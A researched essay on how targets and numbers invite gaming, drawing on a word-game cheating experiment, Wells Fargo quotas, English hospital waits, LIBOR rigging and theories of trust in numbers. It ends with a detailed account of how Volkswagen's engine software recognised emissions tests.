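*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) also found that people who narrowly missed a target were the most tempted to cheat. In the experiment, 154 undergraduates played seven rounds of a word game, with one minute in each round to make words from seven letters. The researchers asked 57 of the students to do their best and gave 44 a goal of nine words a round. The other 53 had the same goal and could earn $2 for each round in which they reached it. Nine words was a hard goal, set at the 90th percentile of a pilot group.

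The students then checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and reports, both without names, in separate sealed boxes. But an extra round had used different letters for each student, so the researchers could match each workbook to its report.

In the do-your-best group, 10.5 per cent of students overstated their performance at least once, compared with 22.7 per cent with a goal alone and 30.2 per cent with a goal and money. The effect of the goal alone was only just statistically significant, and the effect of adding money could easily be chance. The differences were larger near the goal. When students had made exactly eight words, they claimed nine in 15 per cent of cases in the do-your-best group, 34 per cent with a goal, and 48 per cent with a goal and money.

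Students with a goal overstated their results much more often than they understated them, so carelessness doesn't explain this. Money doesn't fully explain it either. The paid students had the full $14 in an envelope and were supposed to return what they hadn't earned, but only one took any money, $1, for a round they admitted missing.

The goals did not significantly increase the number of valid words. But a one-minute round leaves little room for extra effort, so the experiment is much better evidence that goals encourage overstatement than that they fail to improve performance. Hundreds of other studies have found that specific, challenging goals do improve it. *Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, accepts that goals have powerful effects but argues that researchers have overstated the benefits. The effects may also change when goals are repeated. In a 2014 experiment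 by Welsh and Ordóñez, described by the W. P. Carey School of Business, a series of demanding goals increased effort at first. Pursuing such goals often leaves employees drained and less able to control themselves.

### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

At the American bank Wells Fargo, sales goals recurred every year. In 1998, the bank began to focus more on sales volume and to rely on annual sales growth, according to a US Department of Justice summary of what the bank later admitted. The summary, published by FDIC OIG, the inspector general's office of the US deposit insurer, describes "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers, as the core of this approach. The Community Bank division, which served individuals and small businesses, consistently brought in more than half of the company's revenue.

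Wells Fargo's management passed the demand for growth down to employees as sales goals. Reuters' *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to US authorities to resolve account probe* quotes a senior official as saying the bank had admitted pressuring employees to meet "unrealistic sales goals". Between 2002 and 2016, thousands of employees opened millions of accounts under false pretences or without the customer's consent, and accounts that customers had never asked for still counted as sales.

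The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank describes how employees did this, often by creating false bank records and misusing customers' identities. It also states that some senior leaders caused or allowed the conduct, and that the bank failed to deal with it properly although some of its leaders knew about it to varying degrees. This is hard to fit into a model in which employees deceive their employer. Managers who themselves depend on sales growth have less reason to question a good sales figure.

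In 2020 Wells Fargo accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the criminal investigation and related civil cases. Prosecutors agreed not to prosecute the bank if it kept to the terms for three years.

### Hospital waits in England and Scotland

The best evidence that targets can work comes from the same health service that produced the corrected ambulance times. England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. England then set maximum waits for non-emergency hospital treatment and shortened them every year, from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months at the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results and could dismiss managers who missed the targets. Scotland also set limits, but did not publish hospitals' results or threaten managers with dismissal.

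Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared the change in England with the change in Scotland to remove the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. They calculated waits from the dates in patients' treatment records. This was useful because hospitals could suspend patients from the waiting list if they were unfit or unavailable, and the official figures left out the suspended time.

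Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeds fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients. They did not discharge those patients sooner or admit fewer emergencies, and death rates within 30 days of admission fell or stayed about the same.

In 1997/98, the estimated 90th-percentile wait was about 290 days in England and 177 in Scotland. By 2003/04, it was about 217 days in England and 214 in Scotland. England had caught up from a much worse position, and about a third of its relative gain came from waits getting longer in Scotland. England had also begun to catch up before the targets, though by much less.

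Hospitals under more pressure admitted more patients, but they also gamed the figures more. Propper and colleagues measured pressure as the share of waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless they were treated within three months. For each extra percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, suspended about 8 more and removed about 14 more from the list. Some removals are legitimate, as when a patient has died or had treatment elsewhere, and pressure may have prompted hospitals to make some that were overdue. Propper and colleagues found no sign that the practice harmed patients, but they acknowledge that their measures cover only people who received treatment. These findings are compatible with Bevan and Hood's, since death rates would not reveal the 25 patients who lost their sight either.

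*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) also found that targets reduced long waits in England. The size of England's advantage over Scotland depended on whether the paper used published or unpublished data, but both data sets showed the reduction. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England and Wales. Propper and colleagues report that an earlier version of it also found shorter waits under the English targets.

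### Why some targets work

The difference between hospital waits and ambulance times likely comes from how much real work it took to improve each number. Strong penalties can't explain it, because the star ratings applied to both. The surest way to shorten a waiting list is to treat the people on it, and patients want the shorter wait itself. But an ambulance trust could turn a failure into a success by changing a recorded time by a few seconds, and a bank employee could make a sale without involving the customer.

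Whether people can reach the target honestly also matters. The English government announced its waiting limits years in advance and gave hospitals more money. Propper and colleagues found that the extra resources did not account for the shorter waits, but think the resources probably made it easier for hospitals to reorganise. In Chicago, cheating rose in the classrooms furthest behind. The students in the word game had a goal most could not reach, and Wells Fargo admitted that its goals were unrealistic.

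Another advantage of the waiting limit was that it kept falling, so a hospital gained little by leaving patients just inside this year's limit if their waits would exceed next year's. Propper and colleagues found no build-up of patients at the maximum. The eight-minute limit for ambulances stayed the same, so a method of getting just under it remained useful. Propper and colleagues also suggest that staff worked harder because most people already agreed that the waits were too long.

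Outside checks would presumably help, but a lack of them doesn't reliably distinguish the failures from the successes. Hospitals supplied their own waiting-list figures, and auditors who made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three, but waits still fell. None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, and most of the conditions were favourable in the case of hospital waits, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

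## How a number can hide the interest behind it

A Chicago teacher who told the school district that her class had made excellent progress would have persuaded few people, because teachers have an obvious interest in saying so. If she altered the answer sheets instead, the district received the same claim as a test result and usually believed it. A number hides an interest when readers trust it more than they would trust the same claim in the interested party's own words. Even an accurate number can do this, if someone chose it because it suited them and readers would have been warier of that person's opinion.

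The argument that numbers can do this has three premises:

1. Readers treat a figure as the product of a procedure rather than of a speaker.
2. Someone with a stake in the result chose the quantity, the test conditions or the reading.
3. The figure does not show that choice.

If all three premises are true, readers will trust the claim more than they would trust the person who shaped it. At least one is false for many numbers. The second is false for an amateur's rainfall record, since nobody gains from an extra millimetre. The first is false for a company's forecast of its own profits, because most investors remember who wrote it.

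### Three points of entry

The choice of what to measure can reflect the interests of whoever makes it. England's waiting-time target for new eye patients left out follow-up appointments. The government that chose the target had a stake in good results, and it could truthfully report shorter waits while patients lost their sight because their follow-ups were cancelled.

An interest can also shape a number through the conditions of the test. Hospitals that brought in extra staff for the weeks when the government measured emergency waiting times may have recorded every wait correctly, but those weeks were unlike the rest of the year. Volkswagen's software also exploited test conditions.

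Finally, an interested party can produce the reading, as the Chicago teachers did when they changed pupils' answers.

These problems need different checks. Supervising the answer sheets catches a false reading but not the extra hospital staff. To catch those, someone has to measure in a week the hospital did not expect. Neither check would find the missing follow-up appointments.

### LIBOR, a reading produced by interested parties

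The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an average of the interest rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set the interest on loans, and traders used it in derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on something else, in this case an interest rate. The UK Supreme Court, in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), cites an estimate that contracts worth well over $300 trillion relied on it.

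The British Bankers' Association, a trade association, ran LIBOR. Every working day it asked each bank on a panel what rate it could borrow at just before 11 o'clock if it asked for offers and accepted one. For the dollar rate, the association's agent took answers from 16 banks, dropped the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the other eight. A bank usually hadn't borrowed anything at that moment, so an employee, called the submitter, had to estimate the rate. The same banks traded derivatives tied to LIBOR, so they had a stake in the number they helped produce.

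In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed the bank's submitter in London: "WE WOULD PREFER IT HIGHER". The traders expected to receive payments based on one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion. The submitter had been planning to enter 4.29 per cent and entered 4.295 instead. The other seven answers in the middle group were all 4.29, so:

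- published rate = (7 × 4.29 + 4.295) ÷ 8 = 4.290625 per cent

The extra 0.000625 of a percentage point on $15 billion for one month comes to roughly $7,800, at the expense of whoever was on the other side of the trades. Those people owed more because the submitter had turned Connolly's preference for a higher rate into a LIBOR submission, whereas they would have paid nothing extra if he had only told them his preference.

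Dropping the extreme answers only partly protected the average. If a bank lowered its answer from the middle group into the bottom four, another bank's lower answer took its place in the average, which still fell. Traders at Barclays understood this. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the British regulator fined the bank £59.5 million, quotes traders who hoped that Barclays would be "kicked out" of the calculation. In March 2006 they wanted a low three-month rate on a day when about 80 billion in contracts depended on it. The submitter replied, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90 per cent instead of 4.91.

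The regulator counted at least 173 such requests for dollar submissions between January 2005 and May 2009. It compared 111 requests with what Barclays then submitted. It found that about 70 per cent of the submissions matched the request, 14 per cent went against it and the rest were unclear. Some submissions would have matched by chance, so the emails are better evidence than the percentage.

During the financial crisis, the banks had another motive. Anyone with a market data service could see each bank's submission, and a high one suggested that others were afraid to lend to the bank. Few people in 2007 would have believed a bank that simply said it could borrow at a low rate. On 29 November 2007 Barclays saw an offer of one-month dollars at 5.60 per cent. Its submitter meant to enter 5.50 but was overruled on a conference call because that rate would have attracted bad publicity. Barclays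 entered 5.30 instead, a practice bankers called lowballing.

### How far the premises hold

Readers can forget who supplied a number, as happened with LIBOR. In September 2007 Bloomberg reported that Barclays had the highest submissions in three currencies, and asked what was prompting its peers to charge it "premium interest rates". But the submissions were Barclays' own estimates of what it would have to pay, not rates that anybody had charged it. Barclays believed that the other banks' submissions were too low. If it was right, Bloomberg mistook a more candid estimate for a sign that Barclays was weaker than its peers.

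Readers can learn to doubt a figure, however. The *Final Notice* describes a general perception by April 2008 that submissions did not reflect market conditions, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* article as a sign of it. Professionals could notice sooner, as in March 2007, when a hedge fund trader warned a Barclays trader that the bank's very low submission for EURIBOR, a similar rate for the euro, would "draw attention to you guys". The first premise seems to describe a habit that weakens once readers find out who supplies a figure and what the supplier stands to gain.

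Readers could detect the interest behind lowballing much more easily than the interest behind the traders' requests. In the crisis every bank wanted to look healthy, so a sceptical reader knew that the true rates were probably higher. A derivatives trader might want a high rate one day and a low one the next, depending on contracts that outsiders could not see. Careful readers knew from the association's published definition of LIBOR that banks supplied the figures, but not which way to correct them for the traders' requests. The third premise is therefore strongest where a figure hides the direction of an interest as well as its existence.

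People can have a stake in a figure without manipulating it. Barclays received 11 requests for sterling submissions from a trader at another bank and ignored them, and one of its submitters denied ever taking the traders' requests into account. A stake is a reason to check a number, but it isn't enough to work out how wrong the number is.

### Porter, Power, Merry and Nguyen on trust in numbers

The historian Theodore Porter offers an explanation for the first premise in *Culture of Objectivity* (1996). He argues that private, unspoken expertise works best in close-knit groups, whereas explicit and impersonal reasoning suits large audiences who don't know the experts. He puts most quantification in science and bureaucracy in the second category. An institution that outsiders distrust therefore has a reason to replace its judgement with a calculation. In the nineteenth century, British actuaries,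 who assess risks for insurers, managed to resist pressure to spell out how they made decisions, but American accountants in the twentieth century did not. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) of Porter's *Trust in Numbers* concludes that a field's use of quantitative methods is not a sign of its maturity.

If Porter is right, an audience often asks for a number because it would not accept the institution's word. The more the audience distrusts the institution, the more the institution can gain by shaping the number. LIBOR combined Porter's two kinds of knowledge, since a small group of bankers made private judgements that the world treated as an impersonal rate. Porter writes on his university profile that "creative, self-interested deception" often undermines the faith that such simple numerical facts require.

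Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied what happened when this demand for checkable figures spread through British organisations. He found that organisations changed how they worked so that auditors could inspect their work. Auditors increasingly checked whether an organisation had proper systems and records, rather than what results it achieved. A hospital could do well in such an audit by documenting every complaint, even if it resolved none. Power also studied value-for-money audits, which were supposed to establish whether policies worked. According to a case study submitted to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, these audits tended to examine measurable outputs and costs.

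Writing in The Independent in the 1990s, Power warned of fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He objected only that a narrow kind of audit had displaced more local and face-to-face accountability. In *The audit society*, Power (2000) acknowledged that many of his claims needed more empirical support. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) argued that auditing does not inherently undermine what an organisation values and may even enhance it.

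The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry was more concerned with who chooses what to count. She studied indicators, which reduce something complicated, such as the rule of law or violence against women, to figures that can be compared between countries. National and global elites, rather than local communities, usually define the categories. In *A Quiet Exercise of Power*, Merry (2015) considered this an exercise of power in itself. If an indicator of violence counts only cases reported to the police, a country where women trust the police may look more violent than one where they don't, even though nobody has falsified a report. Merry writes in her book, as quoted in *Exposing indicators fragility*, that the makers of indicators "create the world they are measuring".

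In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) discusses people who adopt a metric as their own value. Nguyen tells of a relative who went on holiday with two friends who wore step-counting Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more. Such people take their values "off the rack" when they could adjust them to their own experience. According to the abstract of a talk, Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*, these metrics usually serve the interests of an outside body, such as an institution that needs to manage people. That interest is then better hidden than in LIBOR, because people work towards it believing it is their own. The holiday is only an anecdote and cannot show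 how common this is.

Porter and Merry disagree about who turns to numbers. Porter argues that quantification matters most where elites are weak and have to defend their decisions, whereas Merry sees elites using it on people with less power. Both may be right about the same institution, since an aid agency can be weak in front of the parliament that funds it and powerful in the countries it scores. But if nobody is challenging an elite, Porter would expect it to rely on its own judgement, as the actuaries did, while on Merry's account it would have no reason to stop using numbers.

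Better audits, balanced by other kinds of accountability, would remedy the problem Power describes, but Nguyen's would remain even if the Fitbits were perfectly accurate and their makers had the best intentions. The two friends would still have taken the purpose of their holiday from a device.

### True figures, selectively chosen

Tom Hayes, who traded derivatives tied to yen LIBOR at UBS and then Citigroup, admitted trying to influence submissions in his favour. He argued in his defence that he only wanted submitters to choose a helpful number from the range of rates at which the bank could have borrowed. If a bank could have borrowed at anything from 2.50 to 2.53 per cent, a submission of 2.53 is hard to call false.

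An American appeal court accepted a similar argument in 2022, when it reversed the convictions of Connolly and a colleague. It held that a rate the bank could have obtained was not false, "irrespective of its motivation". English law is stricter. The UK Supreme Court treats a submission as a statement of the submitter's opinion, which is false if the submitter did not hold that opinion. But it ruled that a self-interested motive does not by itself make a submission false, and that juries must decide whether the opinion was genuine. The trial judges had in effect decided this for the juries, so in July 2025 the court quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, though it said there was ample evidence on which properly instructed juries could have convicted them.

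The British investigation had led to nine convictions and 11 acquittals, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). The Court of Appeal quashed the five traders' convictions on 7 October 2026. Two days later it quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty, according to Harris-Davison's *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026). By then, only one of the nine convictions still stood.

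Whether a submission was a crime and whether it disguised an interest are separate questions. A submitter could always stay within the honest range, but pick the top when the traders wanted a high rate and the bottom when they wanted a low one. Each figure would be defensible, and if the two kinds of request were equally common, the errors would even out, so a check of the bank's average accuracy over a year would find nothing wrong. The people on the other side of the trades would still lose a little every time. One Barclays submitter came close to this when he moved his figures by one or two hundredths of a percentage point to suit the traders, while thinking that Barclays could still have raised money at those rates.

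Selecting which figures to report can be just as misleading when every figure is true. Suppose a school teaches ten subjects and has not improved at all, so results in each are equally likely to rise or fall by chance. The probability that at least one rises is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent, so the school can almost always truthfully announce an improvement in something. The announcement is very weak evidence that the school has improved, but it seems strong to a parent who doesn't know there were ten subjects to choose from.

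### When numbers expose an interest

The best objection to this argument is that numbers can also make an interest easier to detect. An outsider has little to test if a company only calls its cars "clean". Stating a quantity and a procedure makes the claim more credible, but it also lets outsiders repeat the measurement and get a different answer without knowing anything about the company's motives. The supervised retests in Chicago contradicted the teachers' results in this way, and independent road tests later contradicted Volkswagen's "clean diesel" claims.

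Many numbers can be checked by measuring again, but only if there is something to measure. LIBOR usually could not be checked this way, because nobody can measure what a bank would have paid for a loan it did not take. The UK Supreme Court thought that in an illiquid market the question seldom, if ever, had a verifiable answer, and certainly not to five decimal places. EONIA, an overnight rate for the euro, was an average of actual transactions, so it could at least be compared with records. Much of the evidence against the LIBOR traders came from their own messages, but the numbers also helped, because the regulator could compare each dated request with a dated submission. It could not have done that with vague assurances about the cost of borrowing.

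Outsiders also need access to information and a reason to look. In March 2008 the British regulator, the Financial Services Authority, asked Barclays what it was paying for one-year funding. The bank's LIBOR submitter intended to say 0.20 percentage points above LIBOR, but after a conversation with a manager, Barclays told the regulator that it was paying LIBOR exactly. The regulator later concluded in a report on its own conduct that the information it had should have led it to consider the likelihood that banks were lowballing their submissions. It had been busy with the financial crisis, and contributing to LIBOR was not a regulated activity.

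Repeating a measurement under the official conditions reproduces any distortion those conditions cause. A second laboratory could have put a Volkswagen through the same emissions test and got the same low reading. Changing the conditions solves that problem, but the test may still measure the wrong quantity. Any number of inspectors could have measured how long new eye patients in England waited for an appointment and agreed to the day, but somebody had to ask about the patients waiting for a follow-up to discover the harm.

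## How Volkswagen's software passed the emissions test

The low NOx readings from Volkswagen's diesels in laboratory tests were accurate. The cars' equipment could keep NOx below the limit, but running it at full strength used more fuel, filled the soot filter faster or meant refilling a fluid tank more often. Volkswagen's software largely avoided these drawbacks by running the equipment at full strength only on trips that looked like a test.

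### What it costs to clean diesel exhaust

A petrol engine mixes fuel and air before they enter the cylinder, where a spark lights the mixture. A diesel engine compresses air alone until it is very hot and then injects the fuel, which ignites without a spark. The fuel has little time to mix with the air, so it burns unevenly. Some of it burns incompletely where there is too little air, leaving soot. Nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into NOx where the flame is hot and oxygen is left over.

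Engineers have several ways to clean this exhaust. *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis of the Volkswagen software by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the drawbacks of each. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine's intake. Exhaust contains less oxygen than fresh air, so the flame is cooler and produces much less NOx. But with less oxygen, more of the fuel burns incompletely, which produces more soot.

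A particulate filter catches soot from the exhaust. As it fills up, exhaust passes through less easily and the engine has to work harder. About every 500 kilometres the car must burn the soot off, which takes 10 to 15 minutes and requires exhaust temperatures that an engine usually reaches only at full load. In town, the engine computer has to raise the temperature artificially, and a car that makes only short trips may never get hot enough. Extra exhaust recirculation produces more soot, so the filter wears out sooner. According to a lawsuit by the State of New York, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, but the company had to meet a standard of 120,000.

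A lean NOx trap is a catalyst that stores NOx from the exhaust. It fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine then has to run on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear it. This uses more fuel and produces more soot, which ends up in the filter.

Urea injection is more effective than a trap. It sprays a solution of urea and water, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to turn NOx into harmless nitrogen and water. But the tank and injection equipment add to the car's price, and regular refills add to its running costs. Carmakers mostly used this system in larger, more expensive cars with engines of three litres or more.

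The United States tightened its NOx limits in steps, and all new cars had to meet the strictest ones from model year 2007. Volkswagen was then designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine, the EA 189, for the American market. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that the supervisors in charge had realised they could not design a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough American customers.

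### A fair test that a computer can recognise

The main American emissions test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, or about 31 minutes, and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. Its speeds imitate a trip through town with frequent stops, and it includes one start with a cold engine and one with a warm engine. The rules also fix the laboratory temperature and the car's condition.

A fixed, published test cycle makes results comparable and is fair to carmakers, who all face the same task. If regulators secretly changed the speeds from car to car, a carmaker that failed could reasonably complain of bad luck. But an engine computer already measures speed, distance and time to run the engine, so it can also compare them with a published cycle. The laboratory's instruments cannot detect this because they analyse only the exhaust.

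Engineers call it "cycle beating" when a car behaves differently during a test, and Volkswagen did not invent it. Contag and colleagues mention Cadillacs that General Motors built from 1991 to 1995, when laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. Switching the air conditioning on made the engine run on a richer fuel mixture, which fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. General Motors had to pay $11 million and recall the cars.

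American law allows emission controls to respond to temperature, speed and similar conditions, but the carmaker must describe and justify any device that does this when it applies to sell the car. Such a device may weaken the controls in normal driving only under conditions that the official test substantially includes, to protect the car against damage or accidents, to start the engine, or in emergency vehicles. None of these exceptions covers a program that weakens the controls whenever the car is not following a test cycle.

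### From engine noise to test detection

Volkswagen's program was called "acoustic condition". According to the New York lawsuit, as Fortune (2016) reported, it began at Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi in 1999. Audi's engineers had found a way to stop large diesel engines clattering at start-up, but the fix made the cars exceed European emission limits. To solve this, Audi used software it called the "Acoustic Function" in European diesels from 2004 to 2008. Volkswagen's engineers adapted the software for American cars in 2006.

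The adapted version ran on the EDC17, an engine computer made by the German supplier Bosch. Contag and colleagues worked out its logic from Bosch's engineering documents and from the code itself. In a version documented in 2009, it worked roughly as follows:

1. When the engine started, the program checked the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil and the pressure of the outside air. The permitted ranges were so wide (−50 to 140 °C for each temperature) that almost every start qualified. The car then began the trip in test mode, with its emission controls fully active.
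2. Once the car had exceeded a set speed, the program kept track of the time since then, t, and of the distance driven, d.
3. It compared d with seven pairs of curves. Each pair gave a lower and an upper limit for the distance at every moment, so that together they formed a band. A trip fitted a band as long as lower(t) ≤ d ≤ upper(t).
4. If the trip left a band even once, the program ruled that band out until the next start. When it had ruled out all seven, it switched the car to road mode.

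Several of these bands closely followed the distance a car covers in an official test. A car driven on a motorway at a steady 100 kilometres per hour covers almost 17 kilometres in ten minutes, while a car on the FTP-75 cycle takes about half an hour to cover that distance. The motorway car therefore soon goes above the FTP-75 band, and a car stuck in a traffic jam eventually falls below it. Test mode could also end more simply, for example when a set time had passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a certain point.

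Bosch's documents also show how the program grew. The versions from 2005 and 2006 had no bands. Five appeared in May 2007, there were seven by early 2009, and later versions had up to ten. At first the acoustic condition affected only fuel injection and, in some versions, fuel pressure, as one might expect from a program for engine noise. By September 2007 it also affected the air supply, which determines how much exhaust the engine recirculates. It began to affect the particulate filter in February 2008 and urea injection in May 2008. According to a Department of Justice announcement, Volkswagen told the engineer James Liang to calibrate the software to recognise specific American test cycles.

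In most of these places, the engine computer used one of two sets of values, such as two target amounts of air or two corrections to the injected fuel, depending on the acoustic condition. This condition was a single yes-or-no signal that any part of the engine software could check, so Volkswagen did not need a separate program to cheat on each emission control.

### The 2.0-litre engines

Volkswagen sold three generations of the 2.0-litre engine in the United States. The older cars used NOx traps and the newer ones urea injection. In September 2015, Volkswagen told regulators that all three generations had a second calibration for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen had therefore kept using such software even after improving the hardware. On the road, these cars could emit up to 40 times as much NOx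 as the standard allowed, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Felix Domke, an independent researcher who later worked on the Contag study, saw his own car, a 2013 Volkswagen Sharan with urea injection, change modes. He bought a similar engine computer on eBay for about 150 euros, extracted its code and then recorded data from the Sharan on a dynamometer. While the car followed the European test cycle, it injected an acceptable amount of AdBlue. As soon as it left the cycle, the amount dropped, in one run to zero.

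Domke's *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015) reports that the car did inject AdBlue on the road, but calculated the amount differently. Domke thought the amount was limited because the catalyst was too cool, and he had not worked out how large the difference was in ordinary driving. His recordings are good evidence that the car's treatment of its exhaust depended on whether it was following the test, but they cover only one European car and one kind of interruption.

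### The 3.0-litre engines

Audi developed the larger 3.0-litre engine, which Volkswagen put into bigger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models. These cars relied on injections of AdBlue, a urea solution, and Audi's engineers programmed them to inject less of it on the road than in the test. According to the plea agreement, a car that always injected enough would have needed a bigger AdBlue tank, which would have made the boot smaller. It would also have needed more frequent refills, and Volkswagen wanted long intervals between services.

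Tests by the EPA's laboratory and two others, in California and Canada, revealed another part of the method. DieselNet's *US EPA finds illegal emission strategy in Volkswagen 3 L engines* (2015) summarises the agency's account. If conditions at start-up matched the beginning of the FTP-75 test, the car entered a mode called "temperature conditioning". In this mode the engine produced less NOx, and its hotter exhaust warmed the catalyst quickly, so the catalyst removed more of the NOx that remained.

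The cleaner mode ran on a timer. The first part of FTP-75 lasts about 1,370 seconds, and the technician then normally switches the engine off and restarts it warm. One second after the first part was due to end, the software changed the injection timing, exhaust gas recirculation and fuel pressure, and the emission controls immediately became less effective. If a drive did not start like a test, the car never entered the cleaner mode. In normal mode it emitted up to nine times the permitted NOx, depending on the model and type of driving.

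A timer is cruder than a set of distance bands, but it was enough to pass a test of known length. It also made the cheating easier to detect, since a laboratory only had to keep the car running past the usual end of the test. The EPA's accusation at first covered only some models from 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen and Audi then told the regulators that the problem extended to all 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

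### Why the engineers added the steering wheel

In about 2012, parts began to fail in some American customers' 2.0-litre cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. The exhaust system was not designed to run in that mode for long, so the extra strain could explain the failures. The Los Angeles Times' *VW engineer from California pleads guilty to conspiracy in emissions scandal* (2016) reported that, according to prosecutors, engineers blamed the same cause for a surge in warranty claims.

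The original design was likely to mistake ordinary trips for tests. Treating a test as an ordinary trip would make the car fail and might expose Volkswagen, whereas treating an ordinary trip as a test only made the car cleaner than Volkswagen had intended. It was therefore safer for the software to begin every trip in test mode and leave it only when the trip no longer matched any known test cycle. But FTP-75 imitates a slow trip through a town, and some customers presumably made very similar trips every day.

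The engineers solved this by reversing the default, so that the cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software recognised a test. Missing a test now mattered more, so they added the angle of the steering wheel as another signal. A driver has no reason to steer on a dynamometer, but even a short trip on the road usually includes a corner.

After a supervisor approved the change in 2013, Volkswagen installed it in new cars and later in existing ones during maintenance. If the engineers had diagnosed the failures correctly, the fault had been lowering some cars' emissions on the road, and fixing it raised them. Volkswagen employees told regulators and customers that the 2014 update was meant to improve the cars.

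Volkswagen's *Emissions Service Action* (2014), a December notice to dealers, may refer to this update. Volkswagen was offering new engine software for Passats from model years 2012 to 2014. In the enclosed letter, it told owners that the software would protect the turbocharger in extreme cold and make sure that emissions were "optimized and operating efficiently". The date and the cars fit Volkswagen's later admission, but neither the notice nor the letter mentions the steering wheel, and nothing in the notice proves that it was the same update.

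In its accusation of September 2015, quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, the EPA listed the position of the steering wheel among the signals that the software used, along with speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure.

Contag and colleagues found a steering check in four versions of the Passat's software, all apparently released on 3 December 2014. The check applied to three of the ten bands in these versions, and ruled them out if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from the centre for longer than a second. These three bands were much looser than the older ones, and one was wide enough to fit ten different test cycles. Many ordinary trips would also fit such a wide band, so Volkswagen needed the steering check to exclude them. With the check, the software could recognise far more tests than before. California's regulator was already investigating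 the company at the time.

### What Contag and colleagues found in 926 versions

Most of what outsiders know about the code comes from the Contag study, which also examined how widespread the code was. The researchers collected firmware images, complete copies of the software in an engine computer. Many came from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops, and others from forums where car enthusiasts trade software to improve their engines. "We found evidence of the fraud right there in public view," said Kirill Levchenko, who led the team, in UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017).

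Checking hundreds of images by hand would have taken too long, so the team wrote a program called CurveDiff. It searched each image for code that looked up two different curves for the same moment and checked whether the distance driven lay between them. It then compared the curves with published test cycles. This method didn't depend on the names programmers had used in the code. A carmaker would also find it hard to give an innocent explanation for a pair of curves that follows an official test for half an hour.

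The paper's introduction gives the number of images as 926, but according to its detailed results, the team ran CurveDiff on 963 images and it finished on 924. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of those, or 44 per cent. At least one band was active in 333 of the 406, while the settings had disabled every band in the other 73. The images covered the years 2009 to 2016 and more than a dozen models.

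Recognising a test is harmless unless something changes as a result, so the team also looked for effects on exhaust gas recirculation. The acoustic condition could influence it in at least 268 of the 406 images, and in 247 of those the settings made a difference. This is the best evidence that the cheating went well beyond a few cars, because it links test detection to an emission control in hundreds of versions.

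The 44 per cent is a share of the images the team could get, not an estimate of how many Volkswagens had a defeat device, because one image may have run in a few cars or in many thousands. Some of the images with bands date from 2016, after the scandal had broken, but the bands alone don't show that those cars still weakened their emission controls on the road. The team matched images to car models with the help of spare-parts websites, which can be wrong.

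CurveDiff analysed code without running it, so it could not measure how much extra NOx any car produced. Some bands in the later images did not match any test cycle the researchers knew. The program could also find only one kind of defeat device, and would have missed software that identified the test from its pattern of speeds or used a timer.

The team found such a timer by hand in the Fiat 500X, a European diesel with a NOx trap. The software had one schedule for clearing the trap during a "homologation cycle" (an official approval test) and another for "real driving". The test schedule could run only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started. That is just under 27 minutes, about as long as many official tests last. After that, the car cleared its trap less often, which saved fuel and reduced wear on the filter but released more NOx. In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler said its diesels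 had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. When the study appeared, the company had not acknowledged a defeat device.

Fiat and Volkswagen both used Bosch's engine computer. Bosch's name is on the documents that describe the two switching mechanisms, and Contag and colleagues found no sign that a carmaker had written any of the code. The carmakers filled in the settings, including the curves, the time limits and the values for each mode. Contag and colleagues call this strong evidence that Bosch created both defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled them.

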